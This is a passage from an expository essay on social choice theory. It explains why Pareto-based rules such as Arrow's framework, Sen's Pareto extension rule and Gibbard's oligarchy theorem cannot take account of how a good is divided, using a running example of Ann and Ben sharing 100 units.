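# Pareto-based social choice and its insensitivity to distribution

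## The Pareto criterion, ordinal preferences and the division of benefits

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn the preferences of a group's members into a judgement about what is better for the group. Economists and philosophers both work in the field, which took its modern form around 1950. Many of its rules build on the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, under which a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement. Few people object to this principle, but it seldom applies, because most decisions worth arguing about help some people at the expense of others.

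### Two people and 100 units

Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 units of a good. Each wants as many units as possible and does not care how many the other gets. An equal split is (50, 50), with Ann's share first, and two alternatives are (49, 51) and (1, 99).

Most people would say that the move from (50, 50) to (49, 51) hardly matters and that the move from (50, 50) to (1, 99) matters a great deal. The Pareto criterion does not rank either pair, because in both Ann prefers (50, 50) and Ben prefers the alternative. Nor does it rank (49, 51) against (1, 99), since Ann prefers the first division and Ben the second.

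Two separate things are missing here, and it is easy to run them together.

The Pareto criterion does not take into account how benefits are divided. Suppose that Ann has 99 units, Ben has 1, and ten more units become available. Giving all ten to Ann produces (109, 1), and giving all ten to Ben produces (99, 11). Both are Pareto improvements, and the criterion does not rank either above the other. Knowing exactly how much Ann and Ben enjoy their units would not change this, because the criterion does not use that information.

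The Pareto criterion also ignores the size of each gain and loss. It uses only *ordinal information*, which is information about which state a person prefers, but not by how much. Ann prefers (50, 50) to both (49, 51) and (1, 99), and ordinal data record these two preferences in the same way. Her loss of one unit therefore prevents the criterion from ranking (49, 51) above (50, 50), just as her loss of 49 units prevents it from ranking (1, 99) above (50, 50). Even a very large gain for Ben would not change this, so the criterion does not rank (49, 500) above (50, 50).

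Unlike the Pareto criterion, utilitarianism uses the sizes of gains and losses, because it ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's utility. But as Amartya Sen points out in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, his 1998 Nobel lecture, the ranking depends only on the total, however unequally people share it. If every unit is worth the same to Ann and to Ben, the total is 100 however the units are divided, so utilitarianism ranks every division equally.

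### The terms, applied to the example

A *social state* is a full description of an outcome, including what each person gets. Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), which founded modern social choice theory, defines it to cover every commodity each person has, the labour each person does, and collective activities, including putting up statues. In the example, a state is just a pair of numbers.

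An *individual ordering* is one person's complete and consistent ranking of the social states, ties allowed. Complete means the person can compare any two states. Consistent means that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. Ann's ordering puts (100, 0) at the top and (0, 100) at the bottom. The definition does not require her to be selfish, and Arrow allowed people to rank states by income equality or by their own relative standing. If Ben disliked inequality enough to prefer (50, 50) to (1, 99), he and Ann would agree about that pair, and the Pareto criterion would rank (50, 50) higher.

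A *profile* is a list of orderings, one for each person. A *collective choice rule* gives a social ranking of the states for each profile it is meant to handle. Arrow required the social ranking to be an ordering too, with no gaps or inconsistencies, and called such a rule a "social welfare function". Other writers require less, for instance by letting the rule leave some pairs unranked.

The weak form of the Pareto criterion ranks one state above another if everyone prefers it. The strong form requires only that someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Suppose Ann and Ben could throw units away. Both forms rank (50, 50) above (49, 49), but only the strong form ranks (50, 50) above (50, 49), because Ann gets 50 units in both states and is indifferent between them.

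A feasible state is *Pareto-optimal* when no other feasible state is better by the strong criterion. So (50, 49) is not Pareto-optimal, since the missing unit could go to Ben. Every division that hands out all 100 units is Pareto-optimal, including (100, 0). Two states form a *conflict pair* if at least two people rank them in opposite ways. There are 101 ways to hand out all 100 units in whole units, and all 5,050 pairs of these divisions are conflict pairs. For this problem, the criterion only rules out leaving units unallocated.

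An *interpersonal comparison* compares one person's level, gain or loss of welfare with another's. Examples are "At (1, 99) Ann is worse off than Ben" and "Ann's loss of 49 units hurts her more than it helps Ben". Saying that Ann has fewer units than Ben compares only their units. Drawing a welfare comparison from it requires an assumption about how units affect people's welfare.

*Anonymity* requires the social ranking to stay the same when people swap preferences. If Ann and Ben swapped orderings, so that Ben now wanted more for Ann, the rule would still have to rank (50, 50) and (1, 99) as before. Anonymity concerns whose preferences count, so it does not by itself make (99, 1) and (1, 99) equally good, which would be a judgement about shares.

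*Independence* is the requirement that the social ranking of two states depend only on how individuals rank those two. Without it, a rule might try to recover the size of a loss from the orderings themselves, by counting the states in between: there are no whole-unit divisions between (50, 50) and (49, 51), and 48 between (50, 50) and (1, 99). Independence rules the count out. (Here it would achieve little anyway, since Ann falls exactly as many places as Ben climbs.)

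Arrow defended the condition with an example from elections. Three voters rank four candidates, with 4 points for first place, 3 for second, and so on. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and the third ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points to 8 for z. If y, whom every voter ranked below x, then dies and the ballots are recounted with 3, 2 and 1 points, x and z tie at 7. Arrow thought it absurd that the result should depend on whether a losing candidate died before or after the poll.

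Arrow was less sure of independence where the orderings express people's tastes for goods. Suppose that everyone accepts a division in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought that the wine-lovers would not then deserve extra bread, because tastes for unavailable goods should not affect the choice among available ones, but he called this a value judgement.

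Finally, *unrestricted domain* requires the rule to work for every possible profile. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, defends this condition on the grounds that a theorist may want one rule for any set of alternatives, without knowing in advance what they are. He remarks that the condition may seem unreasonable when the alternatives are divisions of a fixed total income, since it allows for a person whose utility falls as their income rises.

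### How economists came to work with so little information

Economists did not always limit themselves in this way. The welfare economics of Francis Edgeworth, Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou, which descended from Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, included an argument for moving income from rich to poor. The more money a person has, the less they value an additional pound. A pound is therefore worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the transfer raises total utility, provided it does not reduce production.

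Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their units. Total utility is then 14.142 at (50, 50), 14.141 at (49, 51) and 10.950 at (1, 99). These totals closely match the ordinary reaction that the small shift is trivial and the large one is a serious loss.

The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) objected to moving from one person's valuations to comparisons between people. He argued that observers can settle whether A prefers n to m by asking A or watching what A chooses, but have no such test for whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, a claim we could call hateful but could not refute.

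In the square-root example, multiplying Ben's utility by ten changes the totals to 77.8, 78.4 and 100.5, so (1, 99) now has the highest total of the three divisions. Yet Ann and Ben each rank every division as before, so nobody could detect the change from a record of their preferences.

Robbins called interpersonal comparisons of utility normative, a matter of convention or ethics that economists should not present as science, but he did not ban them, despite his reputation for having done so. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, an article from a free-market institute, quotes his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, in which he described the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction as "more ethical than scientific" but agreed that economists should go on making it and exploring what follows. In the same comment, he described the practical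 implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod as very slender. Sen's lecture credits Robbins with the phrase that people most often quote against comparisons, about every mind being inscrutable to every other, but Robbins was quoting the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons. In the original passage, which Levy and Peart (2016) reproduce, Jevons allowed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another without anyone being able to find out.

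Whatever Robbins intended, many later economists tried to avoid interpersonal comparisons altogether. That left them with people's preference orderings and the Pareto criterion, the basis of what they called the "new welfare economics". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that most changes in public policy hurt some group, so the criterion cannot rank them.

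Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way round this in 1939. On Kaldor's test, a change is an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. The test doesn't help rank divisions of the 100 units. In a move from (50, 50) to (1, 99), Ben would have to give back his whole gain just to restore Ann's position. When the total grows, the test can approve a change that leaves someone much worse off. The move from (50, 50) to (1, 110) passes because Ben could give Ann 50 units, leaving them with (51, 60). If Ben compensates Ann, the Pareto criterion already approves the result, so the test is redundant. If he doesn't, Ann is left with one unit. Tibor Scitovsky also showed that, with several goods, the test can rank x above y and also y above x.

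Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947 held that a full ranking of social states needs explicit ethical judgements about distribution. They wrote social welfare as a function W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where Uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in state x. Samuelson granted that the Pareto conditions rest on weaker and less controversial ethical assumptions, but he thought it pointless to stop there. In a passage that d'Aspremont quotes, he compared doing so to "pouring out a glass of water and then refusing to drink".

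Arrow made the same complaint using the example of an excise tax. Abolishing the tax and suitably redistributing income can in theory benefit everyone, but many different redistributions would do this, and they differ in who benefits most. Society must choose one before it can act, and the Pareto criterion does not determine which.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow then asked how the missing social ranking could be derived from people's orderings alone. Majority voting is the obvious candidate, but Sen notes that it does especially badly when people divide a cake and each wants the largest slice. When three people share 100 units, for example, a majority prefers (0, 60, 40) to (50, 50, 0), since the second and third persons both gain. A majority also prefers (40, 0, 60) to (0, 60, 40), and (50, 50, 0) to (40, 0, 60), so the majority preferences form a cycle.

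Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. The later version of his theorem, now the standard one, assumes a finite number of people, at least two, and at least three social states. No collective choice rule can then return a social ordering for every possible profile (unrestricted domain) while also satisfying the weak Pareto criterion, satisfying independence and having no dictator. A dictator is a person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever anyone else prefers. In place of the Pareto criterion, the 1950 version required that a state never fall in the social ranking because people came to like it more, and that no social preference be ruled out in advance. Arrow interpreted the result in Robbins's terms, saying that if interpersonal comparisons are excluded, the only satisfactory ways of passing from a wide range of individual tastes to social preferences are imposed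 or dictatorial.

Both omissions in the 100-unit example reappear in the theorem. Without interpersonal comparisons, a rule cannot take into account that Ann is worse off than Ben or that her loss is larger than his gain. It might still favour states with more equal shares. But Sen observes that Arrow's conditions together rule this out, because they make the ranking depend only on who prefers which state, not on what the states contain. Sen later proved a theorem about the Pareto extension rule, which follows the strong Pareto criterion and treats every conflict pair as a tie. His better-known "liberal paradox", about a clash between the Pareto criterion and individual rights, is a different theorem.

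The theorem does not apply directly to Ann and Ben. Arrow noticed that where there is only one good and everyone wants more of it, each person has only one possible ordering. There is then only one profile, so conditions on how the social ranking should respond to changes in people's orderings have no effect. One can rank states by the total number of units and break ties with any ordering of the divisions. If more equal divisions are ranked higher, (50, 50) beats (49, 51), which beats (1, 99). This rule respects the Pareto criterion and has no dictator, but the priority it gives to equality comes entirely from whoever wrote the rule, not from Ann's or Ben's ordering.

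Arrow doubted that this escape was worth much outside a world with one good, and adding a second good is enough to block it. He considered three ways for two people to divide ten units of each of two goods. The first person gets 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the second person gets the rest. Between any two of these divisions, each person gets more of one good and less of the other. Even people who care only about their own share might therefore rank the three divisions in any order. A rule has to handle every combination of those orderings, so the impossibility returns.

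## Theorems covering every possible set of preferences

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that return a social ordering. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had taken a standard for individual choice and imposed it on groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes Arrow's later answer that consistency keeps a group's final choice from depending on the path it takes. If a committee splits a long list of options into batches, picks the best from each, and then chooses among the winners, the result should not depend on how it drew up the batches. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a committee can secure this without a full ordering.

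The social ranking need only be complete and *quasi-transitive*, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Ties need not carry over in this way, so x can tie with y, and y with z, while x is better than z. A group with such a ranking can still choose because, as Jain notes in *Domain Conditions and Social Rationality*, a complete and quasi-transitive ranking of finitely many options always has a best option, meaning one that is at least as good as every other. The group can find it by starting at any option and moving to a better one until no better one remains. The search must end because "better than" never leads back to an earlier option.

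### Sen's theorem

Sen proved a theorem using this looser requirement in his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (Theorem 5*3). Suppose there are finitely many people and at least three social states, and a collective choice rule always produces a complete, quasi-transitive social ranking. Then the rule satisfies unrestricted domain, independence, the strong Pareto criterion and anonymity if and only if it is the *Pareto extension rule*.

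Under the Pareto extension rule, x is at least as good as y if and only if someone strictly prefers x to y or everyone finds x at least as good as y. So x is better than y only when someone prefers x and nobody prefers y. In a conflict pair, one person prefers x and another prefers y, so each state is at least as good as the other and they tie.

Suppose again that Ann and Ben can divide up to 100 units and throw some away. (60, 30) ties with both (50, 50) and (45, 45), because Ann prefers (60, 30) in each case and Ben prefers the alternative. But (50, 50) is better than (45, 45), since it gives both people more. If ties were transitive, (50, 50) and (45, 45) would also tie, which would violate the Pareto criterion. The rule therefore returns a quasi-transitive ranking and not an ordering.

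All Pareto-optimal states tie with one another. Neither of two such states can be better than the other by the strong Pareto criterion, so either everyone is indifferent between them or they form a conflict pair, and the rule ties them in both cases. In whole units, Ann and Ben have 5,151 feasible states, of which 101 are Pareto-optimal. All 101 tie, including (50, 50), (49, 51), (1, 99) and (100, 0). Some wasteful states also tie with efficient ones. Ann prefers (2, 0) to (1, 99) and Ben prefers (1, 99), so the two states tie, although (2, 0) wastes 98 units.

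Sen showed in 1969 that quasi-transitivity is compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions, but he did not recommend the rule he used to show this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he remarked at the time that people would not generally find it attractive.

### The proof

The proof in Weymark (1984), *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, makes it easy to see where the ties come from. It relies on *decisive* groups. A group is decisive if society prefers one state to another whenever every member of the group does, whatever everyone else prefers.

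The proof begins with a lemma that a group is decisive over every pair of states if it gets its way over one pair when everyone else disagrees. Suppose that society prefers x to y whenever the group's members prefer x and everyone else prefers y. Take a third state z and a profile in which the members rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. Society prefers x to y because the group gets its way on that pair, and y to z because everyone does. It therefore prefers x to z by quasi-transitivity. The profile does not specify how everyone else ranks x against z, so by independence society prefers x to z whenever the group's members do. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

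The lemma prevents a rule from taking distribution into account. Independence alone would allow a rule to favour Ann on one pair of states and Ben on another, depending on who gets what. Under the lemma, if Ben could get his way over Ann on a one-unit shift from (50, 50) to (49, 51), he could also get his way on a shift from (50, 50) to (0, 100).

Next, Weymark looks for the smallest decisive group. The whole society is decisive by the Pareto criterion, and because the number of people is finite, a smallest decisive group must exist. If it has one member, that person is a dictator.

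If the group has two or more members, each member has a veto. To show this, Weymark takes any two states x and y on which the members are not unanimous, with at least one member preferring x, and adds a third state w. Under unrestricted domain, the rule applies to the following profile, which lists preferred states at the top.

| Members who prefer x | Members who prefer y | Members indifferent between x and y | Everyone outside the group |
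|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | x and y tied | w |
| w | x | w | y |
| y | w | | (x anywhere) |

Every member of the group prefers x to w, so society does too. If society also preferred y to x, then by quasi-transitivity it would prefer y to w. But only the members in the second and third columns prefer y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. Society would be adopting those members' preference over one pair against everyone else's, so by the lemma they would be decisive. That is impossible, because they form a smaller group than the smallest decisive one. So society cannot prefer y to x if even one member of the group prefers x to y.

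In the 100-unit example, suppose that the smallest decisive group is Ann and Ben together, and that society prefers (50, 50) to (1, 99). Both of them prefer (1, 99) to (0, 60), so society must prefer (50, 50) to (0, 60). Only Ann shares that preference, since Ben gets 50 units in (50, 50) and 60 in (0, 60). Ann therefore prevails over Ben on one pair, and by the lemma she is a dictator. If society instead preferred (1, 99) to (50, 50), Ben would be a dictator by the same argument, with (25, 40) as the third state. The lemma uses profiles in which Ann and Ben have quite different tastes, so the argument works only if the rule must handle those profiles too.

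A rule can have only one group that is both decisive and made up of people with vetoes. If there were two, everyone in one group could prefer x to y while someone in the other preferred y to x. Society would then have to prefer x, but that person's veto would prevent it. Anonymity extends the group to everyone, because a rule that gave Ann a veto but denied one to Ben would give different results if they swapped preferences. Ann's veto prevents (1, 99) from ranking above (50, 50), and Ben's veto prevents the reverse. Since the social ranking is complete, the two must tie.

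At this stage every conflict pair ties. The strong Pareto criterion settles the remaining pairs, including those where some people are indifferent.

### Ties and gaps

Weymark also proved a counterpart to Sen's theorem that requires full transitivity but allows the social ranking to leave some pairs unranked. With unrestricted domain, independence, the strong Pareto criterion and anonymity, the only possible rule is then the *strong Pareto rule*, which leaves every conflict pair unranked.

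The proof is the same as above, except that we now suppose only that y is at least as good as x, not that it is better. Society still prefers x to w, so by full transitivity y is again better than w, and the same contradiction follows. So if even one member prefers x to y, society cannot rank y as at least as good as x. If another member prefers y to x, neither state is at least as good as the other, and the pair has no ranking.

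Calling two states equally good is a much stronger claim than leaving them unranked. Suppose someone later finds good evidence that Ann's loss in moving from (50, 50) to (1, 99) outweighs Ben's gain. Someone who uses the strong Pareto rule, which leaves the two states unranked, can add this judgement without contradicting their existing ranking, while someone who has called the states equally good has to withdraw that claim.

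Ties under Sen's rule do not behave much like equal goodness. If two things are equally good, improving one should make it better than the other. But (45, 45) ties with (60, 30), and it still ties after Ann and Ben each receive five more units, which makes it (50, 50).

A committee that treats each tie as permission to switch can also end up making everyone worse off. It could swap (50, 50) for (60, 30), and then (60, 30) for (45, 45). Plott's result does not prevent this, because it assumes the committee carries all tied options forward from each batch. The strong Pareto rule does not prevent it either if the committee feels free to switch between unranked states.

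Despite this difference, the two rules select the same states. Whenever one state is strictly better than another under one rule, it is also strictly better under the other, so both rules leave the same feasible states unbeaten, meaning that no other feasible state is better. These are the 101 full divisions. Each is a best option under Sen's rule, but there is no best option under the strong Pareto rule because none of the 101 is at least as good as the others. As Weymark points out, whether two states tie or have no ranking does not affect which states are unbeaten.

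### From one dictator to a veto for everyone

Without anonymity, the smallest decisive group can be any size. Allan Gibbard proved this version of the result in 1969 but did not publish it until decades later. *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014) responds to Frederic Schick's proposal to escape Arrow's theorem by allowing intransitive ties. Gibbard found that this leads to what he called a "liberum veto oligarchy", in which exactly one group gets its way whenever its members agree, and society is indifferent whenever they disagree. The name comes from the right of any single deputy in the old Polish–Lithuanian parliament to block a decision.

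Arrow's dictator is an oligarchy with one member. Requiring ties to be transitive rules out every larger oligarchy, because disagreements between two members produce ties that are not transitive. Under Sen's rule, the oligarchy is the whole society.

Weymark describes a trade-off along this scale. A dictator gives a nearly complete ranking, with room for ties only where the dictator is indifferent, but nobody else has a say. Each new member spreads power more widely but increases the number of pairs on which members can disagree. If each member's preference between two states were an independent coin flip, two members would agree on half of all pairs, five members on one pair in 16, and ten members on one in 512. When two members divide a fixed amount of a good between themselves and each wants more, they disagree about any two different divisions, which produces a tie.

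Changing the voting threshold does not help much. Suppose a group of five ranks one state above another exactly when at least four members prefer it. Three people rank the states x, y, z, a fourth ranks them z, x, y, and the fifth ranks them y, z, x. Four people prefer x to y, and four prefer y to z, but only three prefer x to z. The group therefore ranks x above y and y above z, but x ties with z, which violates even quasi-transitivity. Call a winning coalition minimal if removing any one member would stop it from winning. Jain considers rules that rank x above y when the people who prefer x form a winning coalition, and shows that such a rule always gives quasi-transitive results only if it has exactly one minimal winning coalition or no winning coalition at all. Unanimity meets this condition because it has one minimal winning coalition, while a four-out-of-five requirement fails it because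 it has five.

### What each condition contributes

Sen's theorem needs all of its conditions. If a theorist drops any one of them, some other rule satisfies the rest.

| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the others |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting, where preferences fit a suitable pattern |
| Independence | Adding up points for places in each person's ranking |
| Strong Pareto | Ranking states by how equal the shares are, whatever anyone prefers |
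| Anonymity | Following one person's preferences, with a second person breaking ties, and so on |
| Quasi-transitivity | Majority voting |
| Completeness | The strong Pareto rule |

Under the weak Pareto criterion, a rule can still take equality into account in some cases. For example, if a dictator is indifferent between Ann and Ben ending up at (50, 50) or (1, 99), the rule can favour the equal split. Weymark calls this a "tiny foothold" for information other than people's preferences. The strong Pareto criterion removes it when everyone has a veto.

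Independence is the most disputed of these conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surprisingly little has been written to justify it since Arrow introduced it. Arrow's own example, in which a candidate dies after the poll, does not seem to illustrate the condition. The death shortens the list of available options but leaves voters' preferences unchanged, while independence is about what should happen when preferences change. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two different conditions, though Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later disagreed.

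In 1963 Arrow gave another argument for independence, that nobody can observe people's preferences about options that are not available. But independence also excludes preferences about options that are available. Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election. A rule that satisfies independence must ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader when it ranks Al Gore against George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and pollsters could count his supporters as easily as anyone else's.

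A better argument for independence comes from strategic voting. If a ranking depends on points, voters can help their favourite by insincerely putting the main rival last. Iain McLean warned that without independence there is "gross manipulability". This is a good reason to want independence in an election, but a weaker one for an analyst who already knows people's preferences and wants to judge which division is better. Economists who drop the condition have built rankings of divisions from people's indifference curves.

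Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, attributes Arrow's result mainly to independence together with "fixity", the assumption that a single social preference relation determines the choice from every set of available options. Allowing ties to be intransitive still leaves an oligarchy, which he calls "vastly unsatisfactory".

Knowing how strongly each person feels does not help without comparisons between people. Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds if the rule uses a numerical utility scale for each person but cannot compare one person's scale with another's, and Weymark notes that the results on oligarchies and the Pareto rules extend in the same way. Suppose that Ann's utility is 50 at (50, 50), 49 at (49, 51) and 1 at (1, 99). She loses 49 times as much utility in moving from (50, 50) to (1, 99) as in moving from (50, 50) to (49, 51), but calculating this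 ratio takes three states. Under independence, the social ranking of two states can depend only on people's utilities in those two states. If scales are not comparable between people, multiplying all of Ann's numbers by 49 must make no difference to the social ranking, yet it turns her loss of 1 into a loss of 49. The rule can therefore use only which of the two states she prefers.

Asking people to make the comparisons themselves does not solve the problem either. *Non-dictatorial extensive social choice* (Kamaga 2007) studies a setting in which each person judges everyone's position, so Ann can say whether being Ben at (1, 99) is better than being Ann at (50, 50). The rule has to combine these judgements, which can conflict. Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that, under conditions like Arrow's, any rule that combines them into a social ordering must have a dictator. Kamaga requires only quasi-transitivity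 and finds one new rule that treats people alike. But under slightly stronger conditions, the only rule left is a direct extension of Sen's, which does not use what people say about any position but their own.

### Restricting what people can prefer

The theorems above do not apply when selfish people divide a single good, because only one preference profile is possible. Other restrictions on preferences allow more profiles, and the results for those cases are less encouraging.

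The best-known restriction that works is to *single-peaked* preferences. The options lie along a line, such as the political spectrum, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then gives an ordering if the number of voters is odd.

Divisions of a good between selfish people rarely fit this pattern. When preferences are single-peaked, one of any three options lies between the other two and so is nobody's worst. But each of the three divisions that produced a majority cycle earlier is the worst for somebody: (0, 60, 40) for the first person, (40, 0, 60) for the second and (50, 50, 0) for the third. With only Ann and Ben, the full divisions of 100 units do lie along a line, but every vote is one against one, so majority voting ties every pair, as Sen's rule does.

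Economists have also studied selfish people who divide several goods and want more of each. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2011) surveys this literature. These people's preferences between many pairs of divisions are easy to predict, since nobody prefers a bundle with less of everything. But a method that Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite developed in 1979 still recovers Arrow's theorem. *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments* (Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton, 2004) uses this method to extend several other theorems.

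The method starts by finding *free triples*, sets of three states that people could still rank in any way. Arrow's three divisions of two goods, in which the first person's bundle is (5, 1), (4, 2) or (3, 3), form a free triple. Arrow's theorem applies to this triple, so someone is a dictator over it. Replacing (5, 1) with (2, 4) gives another free triple, which shares the pair (4, 2) and (3, 3) with the first. Two people cannot both dictate the ranking of that pair, so the same person must be the dictator over both triples. If chains of overlapping triples link all the pairs on which people's preferences can vary, one person is a dictator over all of those pairs. Economists call such a domain *saturating*, and need further conditions to cover the pairs on which a person's preference is predictable.

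The same linking works for Gibbard's theorem, because two different oligarchies cannot both control the shared pair. Deriving Sen's rule from it is harder when people are selfish. Anonymity compares a profile with another in which people have swapped preferences. If Ann and Ben swapped, each would care only about what the other got. A domain of selfish preferences excludes that profile, so anonymity no longer guarantees everyone a veto.

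Bordes and colleagues also weaken the Pareto criterion but still require a social ordering. On a rich enough domain, either all states tie, or there is a dictator, or there is an "inverse dictator" whose preferences society always reverses. The last two are ruled out if the rule must also treat people alike, and treat states alike within any set that people could rank in every possible way. All states must then tie, even when everyone strictly prefers one to another.

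These results all assume either that people's preferences are about their own shares or that they can be about anything. *Measures of Inequality As an Aggregation of Individual Preferences about Income Distribution* (Le Breton and Trannoy, 1987) analyses the case where everyone instead judges divisions by how equal they are. Voters rank the ways of dividing a fixed total among a number of recipients. Each voter's ranking ignores who gets which share, changes smoothly as the shares change, and counts any transfer from a richer to a poorer recipient as an improvement if it narrows the gap between them.

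With two recipients, there is only one such ranking. Every voter puts (50, 50) above (49, 51) and (49, 51) above (1, 99), so the Pareto criterion is enough to rank them. With three recipients, voters can disagree about distributions such as (20, 20, 60) and (10, 40, 50). A voter who cares most about the poorest recipient's share will think the first is more equal, while one who cares most about the richest recipient's share will choose the second.

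Le Breton and Trannoy show exactly when this can happen, using the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total that goes to the poorest recipient, the poorest two, and so on. All voters of this kind agree if one division's curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere, but they can disagree if the curves cross. Here the curves cross because the poorest recipient gets 20 per cent in the first division and 10 in the second, while the poorest two together get 40 per cent in the first and 50 in the second.

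These disagreements are enough for Arrow's theorem to apply again. Le Breton and Trannoy prove that with three or more recipients the domain is saturating, so any rule that combines the voters' rankings into a social ordering and satisfies the weak Pareto criterion and independence must have a dictator. The result also holds with infinitely many recipients. They present it as purely theoretical and do not claim that any real population has such views.

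Anonymity is as restrictive here as usual, because any voter could hold any other voter's view. Applying Sen's theorem to each free triple therefore leads to the Pareto extension rule again, but the rule is far more sensitive to distribution than it is among selfish people. It ranks (34, 33, 33) above (98, 1, 1) because every voter does. Divisions with different sets of shares tie only where their Lorenz curves cross, but the rule still ignores how much more equal a voter thinks one division is than another.

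## Results for one fixed set of preferences

The proofs of Arrow's and Sen's theorems use profiles that may never occur. Paul Samuelson objected in 1967 that such theorems are irrelevant to welfare economics because a society has only one actual profile. Three people ranking three states have 2,197 possible profiles, since each person has 13 possible orderings, counting ties. The function W that Bergson and Samuelson used, known as a Bergson–Samuelson function, has to rank the states for only one of these profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, quote Samuelson's remark about the profile that "it could be any one, but it is only one". They trace the objection to Ian Little, who made it in 1952.

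Sen replied in 1977 that if any profile could be the actual one, economists need a social ordering for every profile, so they still need unrestricted domain. He thought Samuelson was really rejecting conditions that connect the social orderings for different profiles, such as independence. Suppose Ann comes to like wine more, but she and Ben still rank two divisions of bread and wine as they did. Independence requires the social ranking of those two divisions to stay the same, but a Bergson–Samuelson function may change it.

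Arrow gave a similar answer in 1983. Samuelson wanted every society to have a social welfare function, so the real disagreement was about whether different societies' rankings should be consistent with one another. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and call the argument about the number of profiles a red herring.

### The single-profile theorem

Samuelson's objection nevertheless led theorists to look for impossibility results that hold for a single preference profile. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published one in 1976, and Robert Parks independently published another the same year. Pollak gave a neater version in *Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Theory of Social Choice* (1979).

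Independence compares rankings across profiles, so it has no effect when there is only one. These theorists replaced it with *neutrality*, which requires a rule to rank two pairs of states in the same way if both pairs have the same pattern of individual preferences. Ann and Ben disagree in the same way about (50, 50) and (49, 51) as about (50, 50) and (1, 99), so a neutral rule that ranks (50, 50) above (49, 51) must also rank it above (1, 99).

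The theorem also requires the profile to be varied enough. For every combination of rankings that people could have over three states, there must be three states that they actually rank that way. Ann and Ben's profile meets this condition if they can throw units away. For example, if a is the division (1, 2), b is (0, 1) and c is (2, 0), then both people prefer a to b, while Ann likes c best and Ben likes it least.

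If a profile is this varied, any social ordering that satisfies the weak Pareto criterion and neutrality has a dictator.

### The two-person diagram

Fleurbaey and Mongin prove the two-person case with a diagram based on one of Samuelson's. It shows Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis, with a state x at a point such as (50, 50). By the Pareto criterion, everything to the north-east of x is better, since both people prefer it, and everything to the south-west is worse.

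Ann prefers every state south-east of x to x, and Ben prefers x to every such state. Because these states all have the same pattern of preferences relative to x, a neutral rule must rank them all above x, all below x, or all level with it. They cannot all be level with x. If x is (50, 50), for example, then (60, 40) and (55, 30) both lie to its south-east, and if both tied with x, they would also tie with each other by transitivity. But Ann and Ben both prefer (60, 40) to (55, 30), so the Pareto principle requires (60, 40) to rank higher.

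Suppose society ranks every state to the south-east above x, and so sides with Ann. Ann prefers x to any state to the north-west, such as (40, 60), while Ben prefers that state to x. By neutrality, society must side with Ann here too. The same holds for every other pair on which they disagree, so Ann is a dictator. If society instead ranks the states to the south-east below x, Ben is the dictator.

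This leaves pairs on which one person is indifferent. For example, Ann prefers (50, 20) to (30, 20), and Ben is indifferent. The strong Pareto criterion directly implies that society prefers (50, 20). Under the weak criterion, the same result follows by transitivity, because society prefers (50, 20) to (40, 30), where it sides with Ann over Ben, and (40, 30) to (30, 20), as both people do.

Feldman and Serrano point out in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* that the diagram assumes some variety in the profile. There must be two states that everyone ranks the same way, and a third that people disagree about when they compare it with either of them. With two people and the strong Pareto criterion, the theorem requires no more variety than this.

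With three people, it is not enough that everyone prefers one state to another and they disagree about how each compares with a third. In one example, the first person ranks four states a, b, c, d, the second ranks them c, a, b, d, and the third ranks them a, c, d, b. All three prefer c to d and disagree about how each compares with b, yet majority voting gives the ordering a, c, b, d, and nobody is a dictator. Groups of more than two therefore need more varied preferences before the theorem applies.

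The word "dictator" also means less here than in Arrow's theorem. With one profile, it only means that society's ranking agrees with all of one person's strict preferences, which could happen by coincidence. Feldman and Serrano note that if everyone has the same preferences, the Pareto criterion makes everyone a dictator. Anyone who is indifferent between all the states is also a dictator. A dictator matters more when people are dividing a good, because the best division in the social ranking gives the dictator everything.

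### Samuelson's chocolates

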